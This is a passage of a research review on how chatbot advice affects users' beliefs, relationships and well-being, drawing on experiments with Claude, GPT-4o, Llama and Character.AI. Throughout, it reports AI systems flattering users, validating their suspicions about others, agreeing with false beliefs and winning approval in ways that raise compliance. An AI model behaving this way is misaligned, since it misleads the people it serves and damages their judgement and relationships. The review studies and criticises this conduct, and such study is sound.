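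Such advice doesn't have to involve a delusion. In the conversations that could distort beliefs, the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, and the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation. Claude tended to agree with what the user already suspected, or to sound confident about things nobody could know, and it rarely invented facts. Someone who hears that their partner is "clearly a narcissist" can then explain anything the partner does, even an apology, as narcissism.

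This limits what companies can gain from training on hindsight ratings. The method should work reasonably well for advice whose results users can recognise, such as help with a recipe, a tax form or a job application. It is much less reliable for advice about how to interpret other people, where a company would need evidence that doesn't depend on the user's opinion of the advice. If the advice was about a user's sister, for example, that evidence could be whether the two are still in touch, or what the sister would say about it.

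### Experiments on agreement and blame

Randomised experiments can supply the comparison reply that the Claude data lack. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in Science, reports three such experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. A preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had reported two of the three, with 1,604 participants.

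The researchers first measured how often chatbots side with the user. Across 11 models, chatbots endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had decided against all of these posters, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

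In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the poster in one of four such conflicts and read a single reply, which either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum that it was wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions of the model, one instructed to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They had recruited 1,713 people and screened out 881 who couldn't recall a conflict very similar to one of the examples, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business.

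Afterwards, participants in all three experiments rated the replies and said how likely they were to return for similar questions. They also rated how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, trying to improve matters or changing their own behaviour. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed the average answer on a 1-to-7 scale.

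| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The replies that people rated more highly also made them less inclined to make up with the other person. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they knew far more about the conflict than a few paragraphs could tell them. But they still became clearly less willing to make up, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 0.22 to 0.75 points. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and they apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters after a critical reply and in 50%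 after a sycophantic one.

Other results help explain why people might not later discover that a reply had misled them. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, so they gave users less reason to doubt themselves. In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest about as often as the critical one. In the second experiment, sycophantic replies had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

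That experiment also varied whether participants thought a reply came from a person or an AI. They rated replies lower for quality and trust when they thought an AI had written them, but those replies affected their judgement just as much. People may therefore be influenced by advice even when they rate it poorly.

An important weakness of the live chat as a test of advice is that neither version of the chatbot gave sound advice, since each one's verdict was fixed before the participant described the conflict. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants were probably in the right and had good reason to dislike a chatbot that condemned them. For them, being less willing to apologise might even have been the better result. This objection applies less to the imagined conflicts, because the Reddit forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in each one,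 and people still preferred the sycophantic reply.

None of the experiments included a neutral reply for comparison. Cheng and colleagues say that participants often took neutral replies as agreement, which is a reasonable justification for omitting them, but the results therefore show only the gap between praise and blame. An assistant that tactfully questioned the user's account and left the decision to them might lose much less in the ratings than one that blamed them.

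*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to the article in Science, says the findings establish a causal link between how companies align their models and "downstream human behavior". That slightly overstates the findings, because stating an intention or writing a letter for a survey falls short of actually apologizing. The researchers took their measurements straight after the conversation and then told participants that the chatbot's opinion had been assigned in advance. They suggest in the preprint that people may like sycophancy less once they can see it. Asking for a second rating after this disclosure would have been an easy way to test that.

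### What a preference model rewards

High ratings for misleading replies do the most damage if they influence training. To see whether they might, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a distorting reply, for example by asking the assistant to confirm a dubious claim or make a personal decision, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and another Claude model labelled every reply as distorting or not.

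They then used best-of-N sampling, in which the preference model scores N replies and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one. A larger N gives the preference model more influence. Suppose that 90% of the possible replies to a prompt are distorting. If the preference model's scores were unrelated to distortion, the selected reply would be distorting 90% of the time, whatever N was. With a model that always scored distorting replies below the others, the selected reply would be distorting only if all N were, which has a probability of 0.9 to the power of N, or about 3% when N is 32. Sharma and colleagues used the labels to simulate a model like this and one that always scored distorting replies above the others.

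Anthropic's preference model behaved much more like the one that neither favored nor penalized distorting replies. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 replies barely changed the share of distorting ones. This is better than users' thumbs ratings would suggest, so training a preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness may remove some of the bias in those ratings. The candidates often included better replies, but the preference model didn't reliably pick them.

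The labels were noisy, which makes the result less certain. Some replies received different labels for no apparent reason, and others gave identical advice but did not get the distorting label because they added something like "but you know best". Such random errors would help hide any real preference the model had. Even a slight preference could matter, because choosing among 32 replies is a mild form of optimisation, whereas reinforcement learning can compound a slight preference over many updates, as in the soggy cereal café example. The prompts were also synthetic and selected to be difficult, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

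A preference model is only one influence on a finished assistant. Developers also train models on material based on written principles, and Anthropic's principles address this problem directly.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It warns that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest "to their long-term detriment", citing media optimised for engagement or attention as an example. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, with people returning because it improves their lives and not out of compulsion. Claude should also avoid sycophancy and not encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their interest.

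The constitution accepts reliance on Claude if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection", as when someone wants a piece of code and has no wish to learn programming. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about their having other support too. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and avoid paternalism and moralising. These provisions fit Sharma and colleagues' point that handing over a decision is harmful only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that go against the person's values.

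When Anthropic announced the constitution, it said the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. The December conversations took place before publication, so they aren't a test of the new text. Anthropic's analysis of guidance conversations from March and April 2026 still found some sycophantic behaviour, but without a comparison to the period before publication, it can't show whether the constitution helped.

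An expert could check a transcript for flattery, manipulation or encouragement to withdraw from other people, all of which the constitution rejects. It is harder to establish whether someone would endorse their reliance on Claude on reflection, because a person whose beliefs Claude has distorted may still approve after long reflection. Anthropic also wants people to leave their conversations "feeling better off", but the users who thanked Claude for opening their eyes to a conspiracy presumably felt that way.

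Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users, analysing several conversations with the same person, and running randomised trials to collect the evidence their study lacked. They also suggest that companies train preference models on long-term outcomes and that assistants check in with users periodically. A check-in two weeks later could catch many of the regretted text messages. It could catch the false accusation against a sister only if the assistant asked about events, such as when the user last spoke to her, as well as whether the advice had helped.

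## A British trial of AI advice with a follow-up after two to three weeks

Sharma and colleagues called for randomised trials and later check-ins with users, and a British trial had already done both. Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes in July 2025 and questioned them again two to three weeks later. About three-quarters of the people who received personal advice said they had followed it. Their well-being was no better than that of people who had talked to GPT-4o about a hobby.

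### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited a sample that broadly matched the UK's adult population. Each person chose health, careers or relationships as a subject and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often slept badly or felt that their career had stalled. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to nine groups.

People in eight of the groups each discussed a problem of their own with GPT-4o, and the researchers varied its instructions in three ways. It had either detailed or minimal safety rules, and it was told to give either specific, actionable suggestions or general advice. The third difference, which the researchers call personalisation, was whether it could see the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers. The ninth group, a control group of about 256 people, talked about a hobby or interest with a version of GPT-4o that had no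 instructions about advice.

Everyone answered the same questionnaires before the conversation, straight after it and at the follow-up. These covered depression, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work, social life and mood, and the researchers combined 90 of the questions into one well-being score. About 95% of participants came back, at similar rates in every group. The return rate matters because a group can look happier if its unhappy members drop out.

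The trial used the original GPT-4o from May 2024, not the flattering update of April 2025. A second model checked every reply, and GPT-4o rewrote any that looked harmful, so participants received safer advice than ordinary ChatGPT users do.

### The main results

At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. The table gives the main differences between groups. Under the researchers' statistical model, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true difference.

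| Outcome | Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they followed the advice | Personal advice vs hobby | +16 points | 10 to 22 |
| Said they followed the advice | Personalised vs non-personalised advice | +4 points | 0.2 to 8 |
| Change in well-being, straight after | Personal advice vs hobby | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Change in well-being, follow-up | Personal advice vs hobby | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
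| Change in well-being, follow-up | Personalised vs non-personalised advice | +0.05 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Change in well-being, follow-up | Personalised advice vs hobby | 0.00 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

One unit on a score like this is usually about one standard deviation, so all the differences in well-being are small. The safety rules and the actionable suggestions made no clear difference to whether people followed the advice or to their well-being. Personalisation seemed to help a little with both, but its intervals only just exclude zero, and the researchers tested many effects. Even people who received personalised advice were no happier than those who chatted about a hobby.

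Averages can hide harm to a few people, so the researchers also looked at scores on two short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety. Roughly 6–8% of participants got noticeably worse or moved into the range that suggests a clinical problem, and the rates were similar in every group. A company that followed up only the users who had asked for advice would have seen some of them get worse, but it couldn't have known that people who talked about hobbies got worse at about the same rate.

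### Lower than before, or lower than the hobby group?

Luettgau and colleagues' descriptions of the immediate effect on well-being seem to conflict because they use different comparisons. In the abstract, they compare the groups and write that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being". In the discussion, they compare well-being with its level before the conversation and write that the conversations "temporarily boosted well-being".

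People could have scored lower after the advice than after the hobby conversations even if both groups felt better on average than before. For example, if scores rose by 0.12 after the hobby conversations and by 0.03 after the advice (both rises are made up), the advice groups would still be 0.09 behind. The trial shows that people felt slightly worse after discussing a problem with GPT-4o than they would have after talking about a hobby, but it doesn't establish that they felt worse than before the conversation.

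By the follow-up, scores in both groups had returned to roughly where they started. A change since the start is hard to interpret by itself, because other events in those weeks or answering the same 90 questions three times could have caused it. Comparing randomly assigned groups solves this problem, but the result then depends on what the other group did.

### Choosing a control group for advice

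The hobby group also spent 20 minutes with an AI and received advice. GPT-4o made a suggestion in roughly four of every ten messages about hobbies, compared with about nine in ten in the advice groups. The trial therefore compares frequent advice about a problem with less frequent advice about a pleasant subject. The difference at the follow-up would have been zero whether both conversations had helped people equally or neither had helped.

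The trial lacked a group that received no advice, so it can't show that following an AI's advice is unlikely to improve your life. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* presents it as evidence for that claim.

Luettgau and colleagues made this choice because earlier studies had found that people feel happier after talking to a chatbot, and they wanted to know whether discussing a problem added anything to that. In one of those studies, *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), 334 people had three conversations with GPT-4, each lasting about five minutes, on subjects that ranged from gratitude to depression. They rated their happiness from 0 to 100 after each conversation. Another 193 people wrote about the same subjects on their own, for about a minute each.

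The people who talked to GPT-4 were happier on nine of the twelve subjects, and the gap was larger for unpleasant subjects. GPT-4 tended to match people's tone while staying more cheerful, and people discussing something unpleasant gradually adopted GPT-4's tone. Heffner and colleagues asked about happiness only in the moment and did not establish whether it lasts. They suggest that a chatbot that steers people towards cheerful subjects might distract them from working on a problem more deeply.

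Their comparison is weaker than the British trial's. They assigned topics at random but don't report randomly assigning people to chatting or writing, and the two groups had mean ages of 45 and 37. They also excluded 48 of the 382 people who started the chat condition, some of them because they hadn't finished all three conversations. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to give up, the remaining ratings would be too high. Schoene, Lyubomirsky and colleagues (2026) report short-term gains in a larger sample of 2,936 people. Their abstract, *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning In Life*, is for a conference talk marked as withdrawn, and it reports that four structured chatbots improved mood and life satisfaction more than a neutral control did.

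Heffner and colleagues found the biggest benefit when people discussed something painful, while Luettgau and colleagues found that discussing a problem was slightly worse than the alternative. The results are compatible, because talking to an AI about feeling depressed may well be more pleasant than writing about it alone and less pleasant than talking to an AI about gardening.

The right control group depends on the decision being made. For someone choosing between asking a chatbot and asking nobody, the useful comparison is with people who had no conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week trial with such a group. Its 1,364 participants discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. To isolate the effect of advice, researchers would need people to discuss the same problem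 with an AI that listened but suggested nothing, and none of the nine groups in the British trial did that. A company choosing between two versions of its assistant can compare them on the same questions, as the British researchers did to test personalisation.

Comparing two versions of a chatbot can't show what using either version does to people. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for five days, with or without personalisation. People's views of its competence and usefulness changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. But every group used a chatbot, so some of that change could have come from answering the same questions every day.

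### Following advice and benefiting from it

People who said they had followed the advice reported better well-being than people who said they hadn't. The same was true in the hobby group, where the gap was, if anything, larger.

| Gap in well-being change between followers and non-followers | Straight after the conversation | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | +0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
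| Hobby | +0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | +0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

The people who later followed the advice had already improved more than the others when they answered the questions straight after the conversation. Nobody had had time to follow any advice by then, so following it can't explain this early gap, which makes up almost half of the later gap for personal advice and most of it for hobbies. The people who followed the advice may have enjoyed the conversation more, or been readier to make a change in their lives.

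The rest of the gap is also hard to interpret, because the researchers couldn't randomise who followed the advice. It is easier to take up running during a good fortnight than a bad one. Luettgau and colleagues add that some people may report both following the advice and feeling better because they think that is what the researchers expect.

The researchers also asked participants in hindsight, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" The average answer was about the same in the advice and hobby groups. People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, whether it concerned a hobby or a personal problem. Part of that difference comes from the question itself, since someone who ignored the advice has little reason to say that it helped.

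People can follow advice without benefiting from it, so the 75.6% figure is weak evidence of benefit. Someone who already planned to see a doctor about constant tiredness can truthfully report following GPT-4o's suggestion to go. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends that researchers distinguish users' behaviour from their outcomes when measuring the effects of AI.

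People may also overstate how much they follow advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize, paid in real money, to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice much higher in quality than the human advice and found it more convincing. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

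ChatGPT may still have persuaded some people to give more and others to give less, which would leave the average unchanged. When it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90, so there was little reason for the two groups to differ. The experiment does show that people can rate advice highly even when it doesn't visibly change what they do as a group. Maier and colleagues still cite the British trial as a preprint.

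### What the well-being score could detect

The researchers can rule out a large average benefit over hobby conversations, but about a quarter of the people advised could still have benefited modestly. Suppose that 76 of every 100 people follow the advice and that 50 of them would have done the same thing anyway. If each of the other 26 gains 0.15 on the well-being score compared with the hobby group, and nobody else gains anything, the average gain across all 100 is 0.039, which is just inside the trial's upper limit of 0.04.

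The score is also very broad, covering 90 questions. One example of actionable advice in GPT-4o's instructions was to avoid coffee for a few hours before bed. If that worked, it would mainly affect the four questions from the sleep questionnaire. The general well-being score was very stable, with correlations of at least 0.89 between any two of the three measurements. This helps researchers detect small differences between groups, but it also suggests that a single sensible decision won't change the score much.

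Measuring an outcome closer to the advice would be more likely to detect an effect. In a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, described in *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), participants logged their meals daily and answered questions about their mood weekly, so the researchers could see whether diets changed even if moods didn't. However, each kind of advice needs its own measure. For example, meal logs can't be used to evaluate advice about a difficult boss.

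A follow-up after two or three weeks can show whether drinking less coffee helps with sleep, but it is too early to judge most career decisions, since someone who took advice to change jobs might not have had an interview yet. The short interval may be one reason why people who discussed careers were less likely to report following the advice (64.8%) than those who discussed health (73.0%). The friend's restaurant would still have looked promising at this follow-up, because its outcome took 18 months to become clear.

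Waiting longer makes it harder to keep participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, in which only 37.1% answered again about a year later. The British trial kept 95% of its participants, helped by a short wait and a higher rate of pay for the second session. A month-long trial of friendlier and more distant chatbots ran slightly longer and used repeated conversations instead of one.

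### Experts' judgements of the advice

The trial also gave some evidence on process measures. To build the model that checked GPT-4o's replies, the researchers asked clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors to grade thousands of examples of advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). The experts often disagreed. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.35 for medical advice, 0.25 for careers, 0.23 for relationships and 0.11 for mental health.

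The researchers then discarded the grades of experts who rarely agreed with the others, along with the most disputed examples. Trained on the remaining data, the checking model separated clearly safe from clearly harmful advice with 96% accuracy. During the trial, the researchers judged that 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such message.

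These figures are reassuring about obvious harm. But a reply can be harmless without being good advice, as when an assistant tells someone in a failing business to believe in themselves. If experts can barely agree on how harmful a piece of mental-health advice is, they may agree even less on whether it is the best advice for that person. A company could still use expert review, but it would need a detailed scoring scheme and several experts for each conversation.

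### Which product metrics would have approved

A company that counted how many users acted on its advice would have called these conversations a success, because three-quarters of users followed the advice and personalisation raised that figure. If it had also asked users how they felt, it would have found that users who followed the advice were doing better than those who didn't. Without the hobby group, it couldn't have known that the same pattern appears when the advice isn't about a personal problem.

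The company also wouldn't have had to wait three weeks to predict who would report following the advice. People rated their intention to follow it straight after the conversation, and each extra point went with nearly double the odds that they later said they had. Intention is therefore a good surrogate for reported following, but the trial gives no reason to treat it as a surrogate for benefit.

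Engagement would have been less useful. All the conversations lasted about 20 minutes, so their length couldn't distinguish them. Retention means little here because the researchers paid people to return. They also combined the number of messages, questions and objections from each user into a measure of engagement, and found no clear link between it and following the advice.

A company that measured well-being only straight after the conversation would have preferred the hobby chats, even though the dip after advice had disappeared by the follow-up. An assistant trained on that measure might learn to change the subject when someone mentions a problem at work.

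Flattery is the most worrying case. There was no clear link between GPT-4o's overall sycophancy and whether people followed its advice. But when the components of sycophancy were analysed separately, each extra point on the flattery score was associated with about 50% higher odds of following the advice, enough to raise a 75% chance to 82%. Replies that seemed designed to win the user's approval had a similar association. The analysis was exploratory, and users had helped to shape the conversations, so people who were already keen to act may have drawn more compliments from the model. But if flattery does make people more likely to follow advice, a company that rewarded its model for being followed would also reward flattery, whether or not the advice was good.

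## A month of conversations with friendlier and more distant chatbots

The British advice trial gave each participant one conversation, but many people talk to a chatbot every day. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had about 2,000 people in the UK talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and varied how much it acted like a friend. People found the friendlier versions more engaging at first, but most of that advantage wore off. By the end, users of the friendlier versions were keener on AI companionship than users of the distant ones, but their mental health was no better.

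### Varying a chatbot's friendliness

The researchers used pairs of friendly and distant replies to train a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity. They added the vector to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as the model ran, scaled by a multiplier that ranged from −1 for the most distant replies to +1 for the friendliest.

This produced five versions of the same chatbot. The friendlier ones joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and acted as if they wanted to get closer to the user. The distant ones were formal and impersonal.

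Kirk and colleagues recruited a sample of 2,028 adults that matched the UK population in age, gender and race, and 1,996 had at least one conversation. They randomized which version of the chatbot each person got, whether the person discussed personal matters or UK politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Each conversation lasted 5 to 10 minutes. About 91% of those who started reached the last day, and dropout was similar across versions.

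Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again about a month later. This was a separate trial, so participants weren't randomly assigned to have one conversation or twenty.

At the start and end of the month, everyone in the main trial completed standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined the answers to the 23 questions into one score for emotional health and one for social health.

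### How the effects changed over the month

The table compares the two friendlier versions with the two more distant ones. Differences are in points on 0-to-100 scales, except for the health scores, which are in standard deviations (SD).

| Measure | Friendlier minus distant | Path over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, no clear difference | No clear change in the difference |
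| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Fell by 0.12 per session with friendlier versions and 0.04 with distant ones |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with friendlier versions |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with friendlier versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |
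| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) | Compared at the end, allowing for scores at the start |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) | Compared at the end, allowing for scores at the start |

The friendlier chatbots' lead in engagingness shrank over the month, as people found them less engaging and the distant ones more so. A company that compared them on the first day would have found a lead almost three times as large as in the fourth week. It would have avoided this overestimate by asking how helpful the chatbots were, since the friendlier versions had no clear lead in helpfulness at any stage.

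Appeal and attachment both peaked at about half strength (+0.5), not with the friendliest version. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models from various companies and found that the median model released in 2025 was about as friendly as Llama at +0.28, so ordinary chatbots may already be fairly close to the peak.

Friendliness can also make advice worse. In the researchers' tests, Llama's sycophancy score rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a wider range than they used with participants. In a separate study, described in Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), researchers retrained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models made 10–30% more mistakes on subjects such as medical advice and were about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Models retrained to sound colder were as accurate as the originals. Kirk's participants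 rated friendly and distant versions as equally helpful, so if the friendlier ones gave them worse advice, the ratings didn't show it.

The researchers recorded mood only for people who discussed personal matters, just before and after each conversation. The friendlier versions left these people 2.5 points more positive on average. This benefit was small and shrank over the month, from about 3.3 points in the first session to 1.8 in the last if the trends in the table were steady.

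The evidence that attachment grew is less clear. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, but mostly in the final week. In the first three weeks, "finished this week" meant finished until Monday, but in the fourth it meant finished for good, so the rise may reflect the change in meaning rather than growing attachment. That change doesn't explain why people were sadder to lose the friendlier versions, since everyone faced the same ending.

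At the end of the trial, participants could leave or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% said goodbye. Participants' odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to the chatbot only once, though the friendlier versions didn't clearly get more goodbyes than the distant ones.

Friendliness had at most a very small average effect on emotional health, though the results don't rule out an effect of chatbot use itself. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly lower emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people who discussed politics. Those who discussed politics did slightly better than people who had only one conversation, while those who discussed personal matters did about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the personal conversations were a missed opportunity and did no direct harm. In the British advice trial,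 too, discussing a problem was no better for people than chatting about something else.

### Liking a product and wanting more of it

Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure something gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue with it. The two usually go together, but someone may, for example, check a social media app more and more often while enjoying it less and less.

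Kirk and colleagues checked whether liking and wanting separated in each participant. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot, and wanting by their sadness at the end of each week. For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. There was one extra case of this for every 23 people who used a friendlier version instead of a distant one. Among people who discussed personal matters with a friendlier version, there was one extra case for every 11, compared with people who discussed politics with a distant version.

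The researchers call this pattern "dependency", which is a strong word for liking falling while wanting rises. They classified people only by the direction of each trend, so even a tiny fall in liking counted, and the jump in sadness in the last week would have looked like a steady rise in wanting. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which concluded that research hasn't yet shown true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction to chatbots.

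People can have good reason to want something more while liking it less. A person with a bad knee may grow bored of their exercises and still want to continue because the knee is improving. The chatbot results are troubling because people wanted more of the friendlier versions even though there was no sign that their health had benefited.

Return visits and session length mostly reflect wanting, while a satisfaction rating is closer to liking, and neither wanting nor liking necessarily tracks benefit. Someone who used to complain to an assistant at 3 a.m. may stop visiting if it helps them sleep better, but may visit daily if it keeps them company until dawn. Return visits are better evidence of benefit for a tool that people would open only if it works, such as a currency converter. For an assistant that people enjoy talking to, a company would need separate evidence that users are better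 off, even if it measured retention over longer periods, like those in Google's advertising experiments.

The trial can't show how much more often people would choose to visit a friendlier chatbot, because the researchers paid participants to come back and limited the length of the conversations. The closest evidence is what participants said they intended to do.

Distress at losing a chatbot is also evidence that people wanted it. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) describes an analysis of 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two major updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role play, and from 20% to 33% after OpenAI released GPT-5. Julian De Freitas, who led the research, thinks attachment to an AI can bring benefits such as a sense of security. But people can miss a chatbot badly whether or not it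 was improving their lives, and those who post about it on Reddit are probably heavier users than most.

### Five days of relationship advice

In the five-day personalisation trial by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 992 people talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group used a chatbot that remembered previous conversations, another used one with a summary of the user's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third used one with no personal information.

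Closeness to the chatbot started at an average of around 4 and rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 between the first day and the fifth. Perceived usefulness rose by almost as much. Personalisation made no clear difference to either, although people could tell when the chatbot knew things about them. But after the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined than the third group to take the chatbot's advice, perhaps because the chatbot seemed presumptuous, though the gap later narrowed.

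Over Kirk's four weeks, people felt less and less understood, and the friendlier versions became less engaging. A company that stopped testing after five days might instead expect people to feel increasingly close to its chatbot. The trials used different models and questions, so they don't directly contradict each other, but five days may be too short to see the novelty wear off.

The DeepMind researchers asked about closeness, trust in advice and regret, among other things, but their main outcomes didn't include whether anyone's relationships had improved. They found that people in two of the three groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those whose chatbot had the questionnaire summary did not. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the cause of the decline is uncertain.

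The analysis excluded 108 of the 1,107 people who completed the first session because they didn't complete all five. If some of them quit because they had come to find the chatbot useless, the analysis would overstate how much people's opinions of it improved. The possible error is modest when about 10% leave, but it can be much larger in a year-long study.

### A year with Character.AI

Only 439 of the 1,182 US Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions* answered the second survey, an average of 12 months after the first. Most of the others couldn't be reached, because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the site where the researchers had recruited them. Roughly nine in ten of those who could still be reached took part again.

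Losing participants in this way is called attrition, and it distorts results when those who leave differ from those who stay. In this study, people with lower well-being and lighter users of Character.AI were more likely to return. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second, so the drop may partly reflect who came back.

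The average rating can fall even if no user's rating changes, because happier and unhappier users may answer the second survey at different rates. Suppose half of 1,000 users rate their lives 6 all year and the other half rate them 4, for an average of 5. If a quarter of the happier users and half of the unhappier ones answer the second survey, the new average is 4.67.

The researchers tried to correct for dropouts with a method named after the economist James Heckman. They first estimated each person's chance of returning from their original answers and the number of tasks they had completed on Prolific. For everyone who returned, they then calculated the inverse Mills ratio,

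φ(z) / Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the person's estimated chance of returning and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. The ratio is about 1.75 for someone with a 10% chance of returning and 0.35 for someone with an 80% chance. A person who returned against the odds probably had some unrecorded reason, such as more free time. If such reasons also affect well-being, including the ratio in the statistical model should absorb their influence.

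The correction depends on the unrecorded influences following a particular statistical pattern. It also works best with a variable that affects whether people return but has no direct link to their well-being. The number of tasks completed on Prolific might qualify, unless people do more paid surveys when they're unemployed and unhappy. The ratio made almost no difference in the well-being models, which is reassuring only if these assumptions hold.

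After the correction, people who used Character.AI more intensively at the second survey had slightly lower well-being. Use one standard deviation higher was associated with well-being 0.08 standard deviations lower, controlling for initial use and well-being. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person. By the researchers' own estimates, this accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.08, although they say it "mainly explained" the link.

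It is also unclear which came first, because although the study lasted a year, the researchers measured this use, time with others and later well-being in the same survey. Someone who lost their job that spring might then see fewer friends, feel worse and talk to Character.AI more. Use at the start of the year had no clear direct link to well-being at the end. When the researchers simulated measures of use from earlier in the year, the association stayed negative but weakened.

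About three-quarters of the people who answered the second survey were still using chatbots. Heavier use was associated with slightly lower well-being, so a company could be wrong to take continued use as evidence that its chatbot was helping people.

### Why a longer study can be weaker evidence

The table shows how much missing participants could matter in these three studies, using an invented figure of 60% for the share of finishers who were better off at the end. The lowest possible share for all participants assumes that none of the dropouts were better off, and the highest assumes that all of them were.

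| Study | Length | Assigned at random? | Finished | Possible share better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | Yes | 90% | 54–64% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Yes | 91% | 55–64% |
| *Living with AI Companions* | About a year | No | 37% | 22–85% |

With the British advice trial's 95% follow-up rate, the range would be 57–62%. A statistical correction can estimate a likely value within the Character.AI range, but it relies on assumptions about the people who didn't respond to the follow-up.

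Even if all 1,182 people had returned, the study would still have compared people who chose to use Character.AI heavily with people who didn't, and the two groups may have differed in ways no questionnaire recorded. Kirk and colleagues assigned people to chatbot versions at random, so they could attribute differences between the groups to friendliness. After four weeks, they had a fairly clear answer to a narrow question. The Character.AI researchers asked a broader question and followed people for a year, but their answer is uncertain. Studying advice about careers or marriage may still require a year, because the results take that long to appear, but the extra time doesn't make up for the lack of random assignment.

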